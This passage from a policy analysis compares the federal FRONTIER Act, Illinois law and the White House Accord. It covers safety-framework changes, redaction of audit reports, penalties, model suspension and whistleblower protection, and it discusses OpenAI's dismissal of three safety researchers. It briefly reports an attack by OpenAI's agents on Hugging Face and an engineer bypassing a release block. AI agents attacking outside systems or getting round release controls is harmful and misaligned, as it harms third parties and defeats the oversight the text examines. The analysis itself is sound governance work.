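It is reasonable to let developers reject some recommendations, because auditors make mistakes and a recommendation could take months to carry out yet add little safety. But a developer that rejects one should have to explain why and propose an alternative. The Under Secretary could also order an ad hoc assessment to check whether the developer has made the repairs it promised. A simpler remedy is for the board committee to write each accepted repair into the safety framework. The bill would require compliance with the framework, so the developer would break the law if it ran a two-hour test again.

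### Changing the safety framework

The bill would require a yearly review of the developer's framework, but the developer would decide whether the framework needs an update. After a material modification, the developer would have 30 days to publish a justification. A modification is material if it significantly changes how the company assesses, reduces or manages catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary would write more detailed criteria. California's law already requires a yearly review and a published justification within 30 days.

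A company can justify a change after making it, so it could loosen a danger threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. The board committee could prevent this by letting stricter rules take effect immediately but delaying looser ones until 30 days after publication. The company should publish the old and new wording side by side, since readers can easily miss a change from "will" to "may".

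Anthropic gave an example of a published justification when it withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. In the rewritten policy, Anthropic also promised more disclosure through regular Risk Reports.

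This explanation would almost certainly satisfy the FRONTIER Act, which requires a justification but doesn't require anyone to find it convincing. Anthropic's argument depends partly on facts an auditor could check, such as how close its competitors were and how much weaker their safeguards were. The argument is less persuasive when the company is well ahead, because its own releases may then make competitors hurry. A company that loosens a commitment for this reason should also say what would lead it to restore the commitment, such as a law that binds its competitors too.

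### What the public and the government can read

| Audit | What the public gets | What the government gets | Can anyone challenge the redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois compliance audit | A summary and a redacted report | The redacted report | No explicit procedure |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The redacted report, and apparently an unredacted copy for the Under Secretary | No explicit procedure |
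| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The full report, and supporting material on request | Yes; the Under Secretary must review a disputed redaction within 30 days |
| White House Accord | Nothing required | Nothing required | – |

In Illinois, the developer decides what to redact from the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns allow. The developer must also keep an unredacted copy, but DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. The attorney general could probably demand it in an investigation, but would first need grounds to open one, and the developer may have redacted the finding that would provide them. For example, it might redact the finding that an engineer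 bypassed the release block, arguing that this reveals a security weakness. Illinois could solve this by letting a few state officials read the full report at the developer's office.

The federal bill should be clearer about who can see unredacted compliance audit reports. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the U.S. attorney general access to a redacted report on request. Another requires a developer that publishes anything with redactions to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Under Secretary should therefore see the full report, but the attorney general, who would have to bring a case, has no clear right to it.

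The bill also lets companies redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover most of a report about safeguards. In an adequacy report, they may do so only as far as reasonably necessary. Journalists could not obtain the redacted material through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts assessment reports held by the department. Some secrecy is justified because a full report might explain how to get past a model's filters. But the public version can still include how serious each problem is, whether the company accepts the finding and when it will finish the repair. The auditor should confirm that the company's public summary fairly represents the full report.

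### What a breach costs

The FRONTIER Act would allow a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A developer that broke its framework for 60 days could owe $60 million. In Illinois the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York has the same limits, while California's limit stays at $1 million for repeat violations.

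The next table compares these maximums with the revenue of two hypothetical developers. One earns $500 million a year, the level above which Illinois counts a developer as large, and the other earns $20 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation: $1 million | 0.2%, or about 18 hours of revenue | 0.005%, or 26 minutes |
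| Illinois, later violation: $3 million | 0.6%, or about 2 days | 0.015%, or 79 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, 60 days: $60 million | 12%, or about 44 days | 0.3%, or 26 hours |

The Illinois figures are based on the assumption that a 60-day breach is one violation. Neither law firm mentions a rule that counts each day separately. If a court counted each day separately, the maximum would be $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 59, or $178 million. That is almost three times the federal figure, so a developer should get legal advice before assuming the Illinois penalties are small.

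Even the federal penalty may not deter the largest companies. Suppose a model earns $5 million a day and the company would have to withdraw it to fix a safeguard. Leaving it on sale for 60 days would bring in $300 million, against a maximum penalty of $60 million. Some of that revenue would go on running costs, but the rest could still exceed the penalty. A penalty set as a share of revenue would be a better deterrent for companies this large.

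A court order could matter more than a financial penalty. The bill lets the attorney general, and state attorneys general who have opted in, ask a court to order the developer to comply. In Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it gives private individuals no right to sue. Whoever brings the case should seek a smaller penalty when a company found and reported its own breach, because otherwise staff would have a reason not to look for breaches.

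### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the whole model or only part of its use, such as answering biology questions for new customers. It would apply to modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it with a little extra training.

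The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. If the Secretary served the order on 1 June, the developer would have until 11 June to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The order would expire after 45 days, on 16 July, or seven days after the hearing decision if that came sooner. If the Secretary decided on 11 July, that would leave five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

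No court could lift a provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose six weeks of sales because of a preliminary judgment that turned out to be wrong. The hearing offers some protection, since the Secretary must show the evidence and carry the burden of proof, but the Secretary also makes the decision. This arrangement seems acceptable for a danger measured in days, provided the Secretary keeps the order as narrow as possible.

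Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, or $600 million over 60 days. That is 3% of the larger developer's annual revenue. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill is less clear about when the Secretary could use this power. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". But a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material, so a Secretary could read the definition broadly and suspend any model that poses such a risk today. A more cautious Secretary might wait for signs that a disaster was close. On that reading, a two-hour test would probably not justify an order, because it shows only that the company doesn't know how dangerous its model is.

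Even if a verification organisation referred an urgent case, the Secretary would not have to act. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the same ground. This would prevent improvised orders but leave no alternative if the Secretary refused. Congress could instead require a favourable audit before each major release. That would address weak tests before anyone used the model, but because there are so few qualified auditors, it could delay safe models for months.

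The White House Accord does not provide for fines or for suspending a model. If one of its auditors criticised the two-hour test, the company would not have to disclose the criticism outside the company or fix the test by a deadline. A signatory could make its promises enforceable by copying them into its published safety framework, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

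### Protection for people who report problems

Audits also depend on employees who will tell the auditor, the board or the government what went wrong. Illinois adopted California's whistleblower protections, while New York's act has none, according to DLA Piper. Large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Covered employees can also call the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These rules take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin.

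The reporting channel should go to internal audit and the committee's chair as well as to management, because a quarterly summary is too slow for a report about a release next week. Anonymity is also difficult in small teams. If only three people saw the 37% score in the pathogen exercise, a manager could soon guess who had reported it.

The FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and its override of state law could weaken state protections. A state ban on retaliation arguably falls outside the override, but the U.S. House of Representatives summary lists the California and Illinois acts as targets without excluding their whistleblower rules. Congress should state that those rules remain in force, or add its own.

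A more basic gap is that California's law may not protect staff who talk to outside auditors. It mainly protects safety staff who report a serious danger to public authorities or to people inside the company with power to act, and an engineer who answers an auditor's questions may be doing neither. The engineer could then depend on the company's own rules about what staff may share, which can be unclear.

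### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently.

An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation confirmed that the three had mishandled confidential information outside established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. On 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals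 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not published the specific violations.

The researchers dispute this. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they acted within the company's working norms and did not leak a story about its models to the press. They describe each case separately:

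- Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
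- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter describes regular checks with managers and the removal of sensitive details from shared documents.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without exposing confidential material or other employees, and safety staff handle some of its most sensitive secrets. The researchers' account is more specific, but it is their own, and they could have followed informal norms and still broken a written rule. Even if OpenAI enforced its rules in good faith, it could have frightened other staff. The three researchers fear that it did, and that the company may use their dismissal to restrict outside auditors. They ask OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators and to set clear rules for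 working with them.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals expose the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral, but part of the argument holds even if OpenAI was right, because under a voluntary system the company judges its own conduct. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep one of OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight exists.

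OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the groups that received the letter, could appoint an outside lawyer to review the case confidentially. The lawyer would need to find out whether each rule was written down beforehand, whether OpenAI had treated other employees the same way, and whether anyone who decided on the dismissals had a stake in the Hugging Face findings. The committee could publish the lawyer's conclusion and leave out the confidential details.

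Other developers can prepare for a similar dispute before their first audit. They can give staff a written list of what they may share with the auditor and name someone to decide unclear cases within a day. If management wants to dismiss an employee who has dealt with the auditor in the past year, it should first give its reasons in writing to the board committee, which should also hear from the employee. The company could still immediately suspend the employee's access to secrets if it suspected a leak.
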